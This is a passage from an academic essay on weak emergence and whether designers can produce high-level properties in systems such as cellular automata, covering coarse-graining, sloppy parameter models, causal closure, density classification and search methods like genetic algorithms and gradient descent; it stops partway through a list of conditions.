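Israeli and Goldenfeld found a coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants with left and right or black and white exchanged. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspect that with more computing power they would have found coarse-grainings for these too, because the number of possible colourings grows so fast with block size that they could not try them all.

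One success was rule 110, a known universal computer, though its coarse version is trivial. Rule 110 never produces the five cells 01010, so if we colour that block black and all others white, every block is white from the first coarse step onwards. A universal automaton with 14 cell states gave a better result. After filling the gaps in its rule in a particular way, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a four-colour coarse version that tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores the rest.

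Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the space ahead is empty. It can be coarse-grained by grouping the cells into blocks of two. Each block is then "empty", "half full" or "full", and the full regions are traffic jams. A planner could follow the jams in this model without keeping track of individual cars.

These results don't make every high-level property easy to predict. According to Israeli and Goldenfeld, the system determines which coarse descriptions work, and people can only choose among those. A designer who cares about a property that none of them captures still has to simulate the cells.

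### Ghomi's objection to unpredictability

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility rules out only predictions that meet the strictest standards. He says that the halting problem rules out only a single method that works for all cases, and that results about the speed of algorithms apply only in the long run and only to exact answers.

He illustrates the point about speed with bacteria that all divide in each generation. To find how many there are after *n* generations, starting from one, we could count the new bacteria one at a time, which takes 2ⁿ − 1 additions, or double the total *n* times. Doubling is far faster in the long run. But if we add extra operations to the doubling method, counting one by one is quicker for roughly the first ten generations. So the method that is faster as *n* grows without limit may be slower at the times people care about.

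The demand for exact answers matters more in practice. Finding the shortest route through 100 towns may be hopeless, but fast methods can find a good one. Coarse-graining can also make a system predictable by leaving out some detail. Tabatabaei Ghomi also points out that no real forecast is perfectly exact, certain or unlimited in time, and we still call many forecasts successful.

He concludes that Bedau and others who base emergence on irreducibility face a dilemma. If they insist on perfect prediction, every natural phenomenon is unpredictable and so counts as emergent. If they accept ordinary standards of prediction, irreducibility no longer guarantees that anything is unpredictable.

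The philosopher Philippe Huneman, who also defines emergence through computation, may avoid this problem because he requires an emergent phenomenon to show stable high-level regularities as well as unpredictable components. Tabatabaei Ghomi replies that the components remain unpredictable only by the strictest standards, and that it is hard to say how much coarse-graining is allowed before the phenomenon counts as predictable.

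Bedau's better answer is that his definition concerns derivations from the components, so forecasts based on earlier runs, as with the mutation rates in Packard's model, do not count against it. Perfect accuracy is also a reasonable standard for a mathematical model. It still distinguishes between systems, since rule 90 can be predicted perfectly without simulating every step and rule 30, as far as anyone knows, cannot.

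This answer saves the definition, but Tabatabaei Ghomi is right about its practical consequences. An engineer cannot conclude that forecasting a property is hopeless just because the property is weakly emergent. Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument does not show that a usable forecast exists for any particular system, however, so someone still has to find one.

### Exact, approximate and statistical prediction

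An exact prediction gives the state of each component, such as the colour of every cell at step 500. An approximate prediction gives less detail, such as which blocks of cells are black, or allows a margin of error, such as the length of a queue to the nearest hundred metres. A statistical prediction gives how often something happens over many cells, times or runs, but not whether it happens in any particular one.

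A system can allow one kind of prediction and not another. Nobody knows a shortcut for computing the exact centre column of rule 30, and Israeli and Goldenfeld found no coarse version of the rule. But the column looks very regular statistically. Wolfram reports 500,025,038 black cells and 499,974,962 white ones among the first billion. Nobody has proved that the proportions approach one half, but these counts are good evidence that about half of the next million cells will be black. According to MathWorld, Wolfram's mathematical software, Mathematica, used rule 30 to generate random integers in versions before 6.0, a task that benefits from both the even proportions and the lack of an obvious pattern.

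Physical systems usually can't be predicted exactly, even with unlimited time, because that would require knowing their exact starting state. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of an office room containing about 10²⁵ air molecules. Each molecule's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but an engineer who wants to heat the room only needs to know its temperature.

The kind of prediction a designer needs therefore depends on the specification. The road authority needs to know how often jams form at a given speed limit and roughly how long they last. It can estimate both by running its simulator many times with different drivers and arrival times. This may require a great deal of simulation, but nobody has to foresee which driver will brake too hard. A forecast that a language model will answer about 80 per cent of a set of questions correctly is statistical in the same way.

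The designer also needs to know how far to trust such estimates. Tabatabaei Ghomi describes the Brier score, which weather forecasters use to compare the probabilities they gave with what happened. A score of 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. If two forecasters are each right on six days out of ten, the one who is always 60 per cent confident scores 0.48 and the one who is always 90 per cent confident scores 0.66. The second scores worse because the stated confidence is too high, which would mislead anyone who planned around it.

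If a bridge must never collapse under its rated load, a thousand simulated years without a collapse are reassuring but don't prove that it can't happen. Designers can sometimes prove that something will never happen by reasoning about a few components at a time. For example, checking every combination of seven neighbouring cells shows that rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010. This result holds for every starting row and every later step, even though rule 110 is universal and many other questions about its future are undecidable.

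## Which component details matter at the higher level

A high-level property is much easier to design for when most details of the components make no difference to it, because the designer has fewer details to get right and small errors in the rest do no harm. A robust regularity is a high-level pattern that persists when many component details change. For example, some driver in heavy traffic will brake too hard, so we can forecast jams without knowing which driver it will be.

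### Six gliders from a gun and six by accident

Bedau imagines two patterns in the Game of Life that each send out six evenly spaced gliders along the same path. One is a glider gun, which in his illustration fires every 46 steps. The other is a shifting jumble of blocks, blinkers and unstable clusters that contains no gun and happens to release six gliders.

A record of what every cell did explains the gliders in both cases, but only the gun's gliders have a further explanation, which is that guns always fire at regular intervals. Anyone who recognises the gun can conclude that more gliders will follow, that the gun would replace the first six if something destroyed them, and that any other gun firing the same kind of glider would have had the same effect. Bedau also gives an everyday example, in which a transit strike puts so many cars on the road that a whole office is late for work. With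 traffic that dense, there would have been a jam whichever cars had been there.

Bedau considers the accidental stream independent of its cells only in the sense that people have to simulate it. He calls the independence of the gun and the jam "ontological, not merely epistemological", because many different arrangements of components share a real pattern that the history of any one arrangement leaves out.

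The philosopher Jerry Fodor thinks the high-level regularities in the Game of Life are just logical or mathematical constructions out of the low-level ones. Bedau replies that the arrangements of cells that make a gun are as varied as the physical bases of anything that biology or psychology studies. In *Emergence, Reduction and Supervenience*, Butterfield denies that such variety is an obstacle to reduction. He defines emergence as novel and robust behaviour and argues that it is sometimes deducible from a theory of the components.

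The gun seems to support Butterfield. If after 46 steps it has returned to its original arrangement and released a new glider, the next 46 steps must repeat the process, and so on forever. The regularity therefore follows from the rule for cells and a short simulation. Bedau is right that the record of a single run omits the regularity, but that doesn't make it irreducible. A designer can use it on either view.

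Bedau says that a glider gun's stream of gliders would survive changes to the pattern as long as the result was still a gun, but also that changing one cell in the Game of Life can completely alter what follows. Many arrangements therefore make a gun, but changing a single cell in one of them may stop it from working. This matters in manufacturing because parts vary slightly, so every design close to the chosen one has to work too.

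### Stiff and sloppy combinations

Where the settings are numbers, such as reaction rates, people can measure how much each one matters. The physicist James Sethna and his collaborators have done this for models from many sciences. A standard example in Transtrum, Machta and colleagues (2015), in *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond*, is a sum of decaying quantities. With two of them, the total at time *t* is

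*y* = e^(−*at*) + e^(−*bt*),

where *a* and *b* are the decay rates. We could think of two radioactive substances in one sample, with a detector that registers only the total. The table shows the total at *t* = 1 for three choices of the rates.

| *a* | *b* | *y* | Change from first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.7358 | |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.6657 | −0.0700 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7394 | +0.0037 |

Raising both rates has about 19 times the effect of raising one and lowering the other. To see why, we can differentiate. A small change in *a* changes *y* at the rate −*t*e^(−*at*), and a small change in *b* changes it at the rate −*t*e^(−*bt*). If both rates equal *k*, these are the same, so small changes d*a* and d*b* together change *y* by

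−*t*e^(−*kt*)(d*a* + d*b*).

To first order, only the sum *a* + *b* matters. Raising one rate by *d* and lowering the other by *d* has only a second-order effect, about *d*²*t*²e^(−*kt*), which shrinks a hundredfold when *d* shrinks tenfold.

The Fisher information matrix does the same job for any number of parameters. If someone measures *y* at several times with the same random error, taken as one unit, the entry for two parameters is the sum over all measurements of the product of *y*'s rates of change with respect to each parameter. When *a* = *b* = *k*, all four entries equal *S*, the sum of *t*²e^(−2*kt*) over the measurement times.

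Each eigenvector of this matrix is a combination of parameter changes. For a small step in that direction, its eigenvalue is the total squared change in the predictions divided by the square of the step size. Changing both rates equally has eigenvalue 2*S*, and changing them by opposite amounts has eigenvalue 0. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called stiff, and those with small eigenvalues are called sloppy.

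The eigenvalue is exactly 0 because the two rates are equal. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) explains that swapping *a* and *b* gives the same curve, so the surface of possible predictions folds back on itself where *a* = *b*. At *a* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, with measurements at times 1, 2 and 3, the eigenvalues are about 0.288 and 0.0036. A small step in the stiff direction then changes the predictions about nine times as much as an equal step in the sloppy direction.

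Models with dozens of parameters often have eigenvalues that span many powers of ten, with each parameter combination less important than the one before by roughly the same factor. *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models* (Machta, Chachra and colleagues, 2013) shows that this depends on what people observe, using a model of particles hopping along a line. At each step a particle stays put or moves to one of the six nearest sites, and each of these seven possibilities has its own parameter. After one step, people can infer each parameter separately from the number of particles at each site, and all seven are equally important. After many steps, the most important combinations are the ones that set how fast particles appear or disappear, which way they drift and how quickly they spread.

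Two hopping rules show how the remaining details stop mattering over many steps. Under the first, a particle always moves one site, left or right with equal probability. Under the second, it stays put three-quarters of the time and otherwise jumps two sites, in either direction with equal probability. Under both rules, the average displacement per step is zero and the average squared displacement is 1. After one step, the starting site is empty under the first rule and holds 75 per cent of the particles under the second. After 100 steps, it holds about 8 per cent under either rule, and the particles have spread out in almost the same bell curve.

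Machta and colleagues find something similar in a model of a magnet, a grid of "spins" that each point up or down and influence nearby spins. The model has 13 parameters. As the researchers observe fewer spins, spaced further apart, only two combinations of these parameters remain important. They correspond to the temperature and the external magnetic field, the two things an experimenter would adjust in a real magnet.

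### Finding the control knobs

People can often act only on single components, even when the behaviour they want depends on a combination. As Transtrum and colleagues point out, a drug targets a particular protein and a mutation affects a particular gene. A designer therefore needs to know which components make up each important combination.

Transtrum and colleagues give the example of a model of the reactions by which a cell responds to a growth factor, with 29 equations and 48 parameters. They simplify it by finding the least important combination of parameters, taking it to a limit where some parameters become zero or infinite, and refitting the rest. Repeating this leaves a model with 6 equations and 12 parameters that fits the same data. One of the 12 is the product of four of the original parameters divided by the product of three others. Doubling any one of the four doubles it, but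 doubling one of the four and one of the three leaves it unchanged. They describe such combinations as "emergent control knobs".

Controlling the components one at a time can be a poor way to control the whole. In the decay example, fixing *a* precisely helps little if *b* is uncertain, because the total depends mainly on their sum. Measuring the total determines that sum accurately even if neither rate is well known. Transtrum and colleagues make the same point about models of cells, where one unmeasured reaction rate can make a prediction unreliable even when all the others have been measured carefully.

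Eigenvalues also depend on the units chosen for the parameters. Expressing a rate in kilohertz instead of hertz changes them without changing the system. *Sloppy models can be identifiable* (2014) uses the logarithms of the parameters, which amounts to comparing percentage changes, and treats a model as sloppy when the smallest eigenvalue is less than about a thousandth of the largest. This only compares combinations of parameters with each other, so the least important one may still matter. Quinn and colleagues mention that the standard cosmological model of the radiation left over from the early universe is sloppy, but the measurements are precise enough to determine all its parameters. Whether a designer can ignore a combination depends on how much error the specification allows.

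### When a programmer can ignore the hardware

In the hopping model, the details of the components gradually matter less, while in a computer they can be completely irrelevant at the higher level. For example, a program that adds two numbers gives the same total whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing. In *Software in the natural world*, Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024) ask when other systems have levels that are self-contained in this way, and define three kinds of closure.

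A higher level is *informationally closed* if the history of the lower level predicts its future no better than its own history does. In symbols,

I(past of higher level; future of higher level) = I(past of lower level; future of higher level),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

To define *causal closure*, we group lower-level histories that give the same probabilities for everything the higher level might do next, and group higher-level histories in the same way. The higher level is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one, so that every difference that affects its future is visible at that level. Rosas and colleagues prove that a level is causally closed exactly when it is informationally closed, though they add that this supports conclusions about interventions only if the lower-level description leaves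 out nothing relevant.

Each level has a simplest abstract machine that reproduces its behaviour. The machine's states are groups of histories that predict the same future for that level. A higher level is *computationally closed* if merging states of the lower level's machine gives the higher level's machine. When each lower-level state fixes the higher-level state at the same moment, informational closure guarantees computational closure. The reverse isn't true, because a computationally closed level may still omit lower-level differences that affect what it does next.

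A pump can be idle, running or broken, but suppose we describe it only as "working" or "broken". If an idle pump and a running pump each have a 3 per cent chance of breaking in the next hour, knowing whether a working pump is idle or running doesn't help us predict whether it will break. If the chances are 1 per cent when idle and 5 per cent when running, knowing this improves our prediction, so the two-state description isn't closed.

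In general, a grouping passes this test if all the states in a group have the same probability of moving to each of the other groups, a property mathematicians call strong lumpability. Israeli and Goldenfeld's check on blocks of cells tested for the same property in rules that involve no chance. A weaker version holds only for certain starting conditions and can give computational closure without causal closure. Rosas and colleagues warn that this result may break down when the system is not in its usual long-run mix of states, so it could mislead a designer who starts the system in an unusual state.

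A designer can ignore the layer below if the layer they are working on is causally closed and will stay closed under the conditions of use. This closure lets programmers write for many kinds of chip without considering the transistors. Hardware engineers have to maintain it, because an overheated chip may flip a bit, which makes the program's result depend on the transistors.

A closed layer can still behave in complex ways. A programmer may have to run a program to see what it does, though they don't need to simulate the electrons. A closed layer can also be useless. If we put every state of a system into one group, the resulting description is closed because it never changes. Rosas and colleagues note that a component of pure noise is also closed.

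### Causal emergence

Causal emergence, a theory that the neuroscientist Erik Hoel helped develop, scores each level of description by how strongly its states cause the states that follow. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) uses these scores to build systems in which a chosen level stands out.

Their systems have *n* states and known probabilities of moving between them. Imagine setting a system to each state equally often and recording the state that comes next. H(E) is the uncertainty about the next state, in bits, and H(E|C) is the average uncertainty for someone who knows the state before it. Jansma and Hoel define

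- determinism = 1 − H(E|C)/log₂*n*, which is high when each state has few possible successors;
- specificity = H(E)/log₂*n*, which is high when different states lead to different successors;
- CP = determinism + specificity − 1 = [H(E) − H(E|C)]/log₂*n*.

CP, short for "causal primitives", runs from 0 to 1. Each way of grouping a system's states gives a new description with its own CP, and a system with eight states has 4,140 possible descriptions, including the ungrouped one. In one six-state system, the ungrouped description scores 0.63, a poor grouping scores 0.13 and a good one scores 0.84. A grouping counts as emergent if it scores higher than every finer description that could be merged further to produce it.

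Jansma and Hoel use cycles to control where the emergence appears. For example, eight states can form two separate cycles of four. Each state has a 20 per cent chance of staying put and an 80 per cent chance of moving to the next state in its cycle.

| Description | Number of states | CP |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 8 | 0.76 |
| Neighbouring pairs within each cycle | 4 | 0.51 |
| Each cycle as one state | 2 | 1 |

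Pairing neighbouring states makes things worse, because the first state of a pair always leads to a state in the same pair, while the second usually leads out of it. Treating each cycle as one state removes all uncertainty. A designer who wanted the best description to have four states instead of two could use one cycle of five states and three states that lead only back to themselves. In the seven-state systems that Jansma and Hoel built from such pieces, only one grouping out of the 877 possible descriptions added anything to the ungrouped system.

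This is design in the full sense, but Jansma and Hoel could choose every transition directly, which few designers can do. The system also can't leave the cycle it started in, so we can tell which cycle it will be in after a million steps without simulating it. Because this short-cut derivation exists, that fact is not weakly emergent by Bedau's definition.

A higher CP may not mean stronger causation. In the two-cycle system, knowing the present state removes 2.28 bits of uncertainty about the next state in the ungrouped description and only 1 bit in the grouped one. The grouped description scores higher because CP divides the number of bits by log₂*n*, which falls from 3 to 1. The grouped description also gets a perfect score although nothing ever changes in it, so a designer who wants a system to do something cannot rely on CP alone.

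Another objection is to setting every state equally often. In the system with one cycle of five, the cycle receives five-eighths of the interventions in the ungrouped description but a quarter in the grouped one, so the two scores come from different experiments. Jansma and Hoel defend the choice with the example of a light switch, which people test by putting it up or down, without counting the atoms in each position. They also argue that causal emergence can appear under other choices, and that the current version of the theory avoids earlier mathematical criticisms.

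They did not require a grouped description to preserve the original system's behaviour, which closure requires. They say that adding this requirement made no significant difference, but they do not show the data. Their largest systems have 40 states, far fewer than even a small Game of Life grid.

### When nothing a designer changes makes a difference

A high-level property is reliable when it is insensitive to changes in its components. Transtrum and colleagues discuss the daily clock of cyanobacteria, which keeps a 24-hour rhythm across a range of temperatures over which its chemical reactions should double in speed. They suggest that evolution may have needed to tune only a few stiff combinations of parameters, meaning those that strongly affect the rhythm. They add that individuals can differ widely along the sloppy directions, which have little effect, without harm, and that this gives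 later generations more varied starting points for change.

The same insensitivity can leave a designer with very little control over the higher level. In the hopping model, no choice of the seven probabilities will produce two separate clusters of particles after a thousand steps, because the particles spread into a bell curve whatever the probabilities are.

Bedau describes two relatives of the Game of Life that show the problem more clearly. In 3-3 Life, a cell is on at the next step only if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, whatever its own state. Every starting pattern soon shrinks to at most a few still or blinking pieces. In 2-2 Life, where the number is two, almost every starting pattern grows into a spreading, chaotic "slime". Changing some or even all of the starting cells hardly ever alters this. No arrangement of cells in either grid will produce a computer.

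In the Game of Life, the state of one cell can change everything that follows, so no typical outcome holds regardless of such details. This sensitivity is part of what lets people build logic gates and whole computers in it, but they have to place cells precisely because one misplaced cell can ruin the machine.

A high-level property may barely respond to changes in one kind of setting but respond strongly to changes in another. For example, no starting pattern makes 3-3 Life grow for ever, but letting live cells with two neighbours stay on turns the rule into the Game of Life, where a pattern called a glider gun grows for ever. Computer engineers deliberately design chips so that small variations in voltage don't affect a calculation, while changing one character of the program can affect it greatly. In systems not designed this way, the details that matter may be hard to find or impossible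 to change.

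## Why being able to simulate a property does not mean being able to produce it

Premise 3 of the design argument is that anyone who can test whether a setting produces a property can find a setting that does, by testing until one passes. This works only if such a setting exists, the tests reach it in reasonable time, and the tester knows what counts as a pass.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

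The forward problem is to work out which property the system has, given a setting. The inverse problem is to find a setting that produces a property we want.

Suppose one cell in a long row holds one unit of dye. At each step, every cell passes a fraction *θ* of its dye to each of its two neighbours and keeps the rest, so *θ* can be anything from 0 to ½. After one step the first cell holds 1 − 2*θ* and each neighbour holds *θ*. After two steps the first cell holds

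(1 − 2*θ*)² + 2*θ*² = 1 − 4*θ* + 6*θ*².

The forward problem has one answer for every *θ*. If *θ* is 0.1, for example, the cell ends with 0.66 units. The inverse problem can have more than one answer, or none. If we want the cell to end with 0.5 units, *θ* can be either 1/6 or ½. If we want 0.2 units, no value of *θ* works, because the amount never falls below ⅓.

In *The Forward/Inverse Duality of Controlled Emergence*, Li, Ren and Lu (2026) call the inverse problem ill-posed in general, meaning that a solution may not exist, may not be unique, or may change abruptly when the target changes slightly. A designer needs only one solution, so having several is rarely a problem, but if none exists, the target cannot be reached.

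The dye has a short-cut formula, so these difficulties do not come from weak emergence. Weak emergence adds another difficulty, because without such a formula the designer cannot solve for *θ* and has to search for it.

### A target that no rule can reach

Density classification is a task for a ring of cells that are each 1 or 0. If more than half of the cells start as 1, every cell should end as 1; otherwise, every cell should end as 0. The number of cells is odd to avoid ties. An ordinary computer program can count the 1s. In a cellular automaton, however, each cell sees only a few neighbours, and *Density Classification Quality of the Traffic-majority Rules* (2014) points out that no cell is special enough to act as an organiser.

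In *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das tested an obvious rule, in which each cell copies the majority in its seven-cell neighbourhood, and measured an accuracy of zero. Blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s formed, and the boundaries between them did not move.

In 1995 Land and Belew proved that no two-state rule performs the task perfectly on rings of every size. A short argument shows why, for rules in which each cell sees three neighbours on either side:

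1. A perfect rule never changes which state has the majority. If a ring with more 1s became a ring with more 0s, the rule would have to turn the second ring into all 0s, which is the wrong answer for the first.
2. When a ring with more 1s turns into all 1s, the number of 1s must rise at some step. Take the ring just before that step, and suppose it has *k* 1s, which become at least *k* + 1.
3. Cut this ring open, join seven copies of it end to end, and add enough 0s to make a ring of 14*k* + 1 cells. The new ring has 7*k* 1s, so the 0s have a majority of one.
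4. Apply the rule once. Every cell in the copies changes as before, except perhaps the three at each end, which now see some of the added 0s. At least 7(*k* + 1) − 6 = 7*k* + 1 cells are now 1, so the majority has changed, which step 1 rules out.

The proof relies on the requirement that the rule work on rings of every size. On a ring of seven cells, each cell's neighborhood covers the whole ring, so setting each cell to the majority state gives the right answer in one step. Whether a solution exists therefore depends on what the designer requires.

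It also depends on what the designer may change. Fukś, in *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules*, gets perfect results by using one rule for a while and then switching to another. The first is rule 184, the traffic model, with each 1 as a car heading right. The second is rule 232, in which each cell copies the majority among itself and its two nearest neighbours. Here they classify a ring of seven cells with four 1s:

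| Step | Rule just applied | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 1111000 |
| 1 | 184 | 1110100 |
| 2 | 184 | 1101010 |
| 3 | 184 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 184 | 0101011 |
| 5 | 232 | 1010111 |
| 6 | 232 | 1101111 |
| 7 | 232 | 1111111 |

Rule 184 spreads the cars (1s) out until no two empty cells are adjacent. Only the majority state then forms blocks of adjacent cells, which rule 232 expands. *Necessary conditions for density classification by cellular automata* (Capcarrère and Sipper, 2001) proves that a rule that classifies density must keep it constant. Rule 184 does so because cars never appear or vanish, but a rule that turns a mixed ring into all 1s changes the density.

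Crutchfield and colleagues note that Fukś's solution needs a central controller to count the steps and switch the rules. Another way to relax the problem's constraints is to let the cells act partly at random. According to *Two-dimensional traffic rules and the density classification problem* (2016), one family of such rules can make the chance of error as small as the designer likes, but never zero.

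### Too many settings to try

When the number of settings is finite and each test ends, testing them all will either find a solution or show that none exists, but this can take too long.

In the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends only on its own state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. There are two possible states and nine possible counts, so a rule of this kind specifies whether the cell will be on or off in each of 18 cases. That makes 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. At one second per rule, a computer could test them all in about three days.

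If the rule may also depend on which neighbours are on, it needs an entry for each of the 2⁹ = 512 arrangements of nine cells. There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, such rules, and no computer could test more than a tiny fraction of them. Even testing all 2¹²⁸ one-dimensional rules with seven-cell neighbourhoods would take about 10²² years at a billion rules per second. *Fitness landscape of the cellular automata majority problem* (2007) describes exhaustive search as infeasible except for the 256 elementary rules and perhaps the rules that use two neighbours on either side of each cell.

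A large number of possible settings makes a problem hard when we don't know which ones to try. But if we want a rule that turns every cell off, we can write it down at once, although it is one of 2⁵¹² possible rules.

### Small changes with large effects

Making small changes to a setting that almost works helps a designer only if similar settings tend to give similar results. The table compares the Game of Life with the two variants that Bedau describes, 3-3 Life and 2-2 Life. Under all three rules, any cell not covered by the table is off at the next step.

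| Cell now | Neighbours on | Game of Life | 3-3 Life | 2-2 Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 2 | off | off | on |
| Off | 3 | on | on | off |
| On | 2 | on | off | on |
| On | 3 | on | on | off |

The rule table for 3-3 Life differs from that of the Game of Life in one entry out of 18, and the table for 2-2 Life differs in three. Yet a vertical line of three live cells, which blinks forever in the Game of Life, vanishes after two steps in 3-3 Life. In 2-2 Life, the line becomes an X of five live cells after one step and has grown to eight live cells after four.

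Bedau ran all three rules from the same random pattern. 3-3 Life collapsed and 2-2 Life spread chaotically, as they do from almost any start. The Game of Life settled after many hundreds of steps into more than sixty still or blinking pieces, along with a few escaping gliders. Someone looking for a rule that supports computers who had reached 3-3 Life would see nothing to suggest that changing one entry would produce such a rule.

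How small a change looks also depends on how the designer writes the settings down. The Game of Life and 3-3 Life differ by one entry in the shorter table but by 28 of the 512 entries in the longer one, because there are 28 ways to choose two neighbours out of eight. For systems with numerical settings, the stiff and sloppy combinations show which changes have large effects, though only near the setting where they were measured.

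### Targets that are hard to state

Density classification has a clear target, but someone who wants a rule that produces "lifelike" patterns must define "lifelike" before a computer can test for it. If the designer asks for as many on cells as possible after a thousand steps, the best rule is All Life, which just fills the grid.

The designer could watch every rule run and pick the ones they like. At one minute each, the 262,144 simpler rules would take about six months of continuous watching. The designer might find something wonderful this way, but they would not have designed it, because they would have recognised the property only on seeing it.

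Sometimes people cannot describe a target until they have seen an example. Nobody, for instance, could have asked for a gun that fires gliders before they had the idea of a glider.

### Searching by selection

A search can succeed after testing very few of the settings if partial success tells it where to look next. Crutchfield and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding, to look for rules that classify density:

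1. Make 100 random rules, each a string of 128 bits, with one bit for every possible arrangement of seven neighbouring cells.
2. Run each rule on 100 random rings of 149 cells for up to 298 steps, and count how many it classifies correctly.
3. Keep the best 20 rules.
4. Make 80 new ones by cutting two of the best at the same random place and swapping their ends, then flipping each bit with a probability of 0.016. This changes about two bits per rule.
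5. Repeat for 100 generations.

They did this 300 times and then tested the results on 10,000 new rings. Most of these rings had almost equal numbers of 1s and 0s, which makes them the hardest to classify. Each run ended with one of three strategies. The table gives the accuracy of one good example of each.

| Strategy | Runs that found it | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
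| Always give the same answer | 11 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Expand large blocks | 280 | 0.656 | 0.523 | 0.504 |
| Compare regions | 9 | 0.775 | 0.740 | 0.728 |

The block-expanding rule in the table turns the ring into all 1s unless the ring contains about eight 0s in a row, in which case it expands that block to fill the ring. This is a reasonable guess on a small ring, where a long block of 0s suggests that 0s are in the majority. On a large ring such a block usually appears by chance, and the rule does little better than random guessing. The search selected rules of this type because they scored about 0.9 on the easier rings it used for testing, but those scores were a poor substitute for the real target.

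The best strategy compares the sizes of neighbouring regions. The boundary stays still where 1s on the left meet 0s on the right. If 0s are on the left and 1s on the right, a chequered region appears between them and grows at the same speed in both directions. The chequered region reaches the far side of the smaller region first and cuts it off, so the larger region survives. The process then repeats between larger and larger regions.

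As with the farmer's cows, the researchers designed the trait, accuracy, but this mechanism arose spontaneously. They traced one successful rule back through its ancestors and found that later improvements depended on earlier ones, and on some changes that had no effect on accuracy when they first appeared.

Only 3 per cent of the runs found a rule that compares regions, but a designer can rely less on luck by repeating the search and testing what it finds. At that rate, 100 runs have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one such rule. The 300 runs together tested at most three million of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible rules.

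Later searches did better. One reached 0.828 on 149 cells with about 2,500 times as much computing. Another, which adjusted its test rings as it ran, reached 0.863 on 149 cells and 0.804 on 999. None could have reached 1 for every ring size.

### Searching by slope

When the settings are numbers and the outcome changes smoothly with them, a designer can also work out which way to move each number. This method is gradient descent. We measure the error by a loss *L*, such as the squared difference between the outcome and the target, and change the setting by

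*θ*_new = *θ* − *η* × d*L*/d*θ*,

where *η* is a small number that controls the size of the step.

In the dye example, let the target be 0.5 units and start with *θ* = 0.1. We can calculate the slope while running the simulation. After one step, the first cell holds 0.8 units, which changes at a rate of −2 as *θ* increases. Each neighbour holds 0.1, which changes at a rate of 1. In the second step the first cell keeps a fraction 1 − 2*θ* of its dye and receives *θ* times the dye in each neighbour. By the product rule, its final amount, 0.66, changes at the rate

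(−2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × −2) + (2 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 1) = −2.8.

The slope of the loss is therefore 2 × (0.66 − 0.5) × (−2.8) = −0.896. With *η* = 0.05, the new *θ* is 0.1 + 0.0448 = 0.1448. The cell now ends with about 0.547 units, so one step has reduced the error from 0.16 to 0.047. Further steps bring *θ* closer to 1/6.

We used only the simulation, not the formula for the final amount, so the method does not require a short-cut derivation. It also works for many settings at once. Finding the slopes for a million settings by changing them one at a time would take a million simulations, but working backwards through a single recorded run gives all million slopes with a few times the computation of that run. Engineers train neural networks this way.

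Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and the rule in the Game of Life has none, because each cell is either on or off, unless someone replaces the rule with a smooth version. Slopes also become useless in very sensitive systems. If every step doubles a small difference, fifty steps multiply it by about 10¹⁵, so the slope describes the effect of only extremely small changes to the setting. Gradient descent also cannot reach a target that no setting produces. If we ask for 0.2 units of dye, it settles at *θ* = ⅓, where the cell still holds ⅓ of a unit.

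### Can engineers plan for emergence?

In *Types and Forms of Emergence*, the computer scientist Jochen Fromm sees no conflict between emergence and purpose in simple cases. He counts the function of a clock as an emergent property that people intend and can predict, because each part has one fixed role. He considers weak emergence predictable in principle, though not in every detail.

In *On Engineering and Emergence*, Fromm finds no formal method for getting from a wanted pattern to a rule in systems whose parts change roles. He recommends the scientific method instead, in which the designer guesses a rule, predicts its effects, runs it and revises the guess. Edgar Codd designed a self-reproducing cellular automaton in roughly this way. He first chose some simple functions that the cells would need to perform, then defined the rule piece by piece on a computer, backing up whenever a piece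 had unwanted effects. His automaton needed 8 states per cell, while John von Neumann's earlier one had 29.

Fromm compares finding components that produce a desired property with finding the few functions that generate a given fractal image, such as a fern. Drawing the fern from the functions is easy, but working out the functions from the fern is so hard that people joked about a "graduate student algorithm," which meant locking a student in a room with a computer and waiting.

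Fromm concludes that engineering emergence is the same problem as science in general, which is to find simple rules behind complex patterns. This comparison overlooks that a scientist who studies a real pattern knows that something produces it, while a designer may be looking for a rule that does not exist. Fromm does accept that his method cannot guarantee a solution.

Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère (1999) link emergence to surprise, a view that Bedau mentions but sets aside as subjective. Surprise is a poor guide to whether anyone designed something. People can specify an accuracy, obtain it, and still be surprised by the mechanism. They will also stop being surprised once they understand the mechanism, but that does not change whether they specified it beforehand.

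Li and colleagues try to give designers a more formal method. They measure control as the probability that a system stays within its target for a whole run, and they ask how tightly a designer should constrain its parts. Their criterion is that the weakest constraint that gives enough control should be no tighter than the point where the loss of adaptability from further tightening outweighs the gain.

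This is still a proposal. Li and colleagues list three bounds on the size of a system as proved, but call their main claims working hypotheses or conjectures. Two of the bounds are narrower than they look. Under one, a system whose readout is a weighted sum needs at least as many components as it has distinguishable high-level states. But three on/off cells with weights 1, 2 and 4 give eight different totals, so the bound needs some further assumption. The other limits the number of components by how many connections each has, but it applies to randomly connected networks. A Game of Life grid, where every cell has eight neighbours, can be any size.

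The model also contradicts a hypothesis it is meant to support. The hypothesis is that mild constraints improve adaptability, but in the model any constraint reduces it. Li and colleagues say their small pilot experiment tests none of the hypotheses, and that their opening story of a drone swarm that fails under tight constraints is an illustration.

### A repaired premise 3

Premise 3 becomes defensible with three conditions. Someone who can test settings for a wanted property can find one that yields it if:

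- such a setting exists among those they are able to choose;
- they can state the property in advance as a test;
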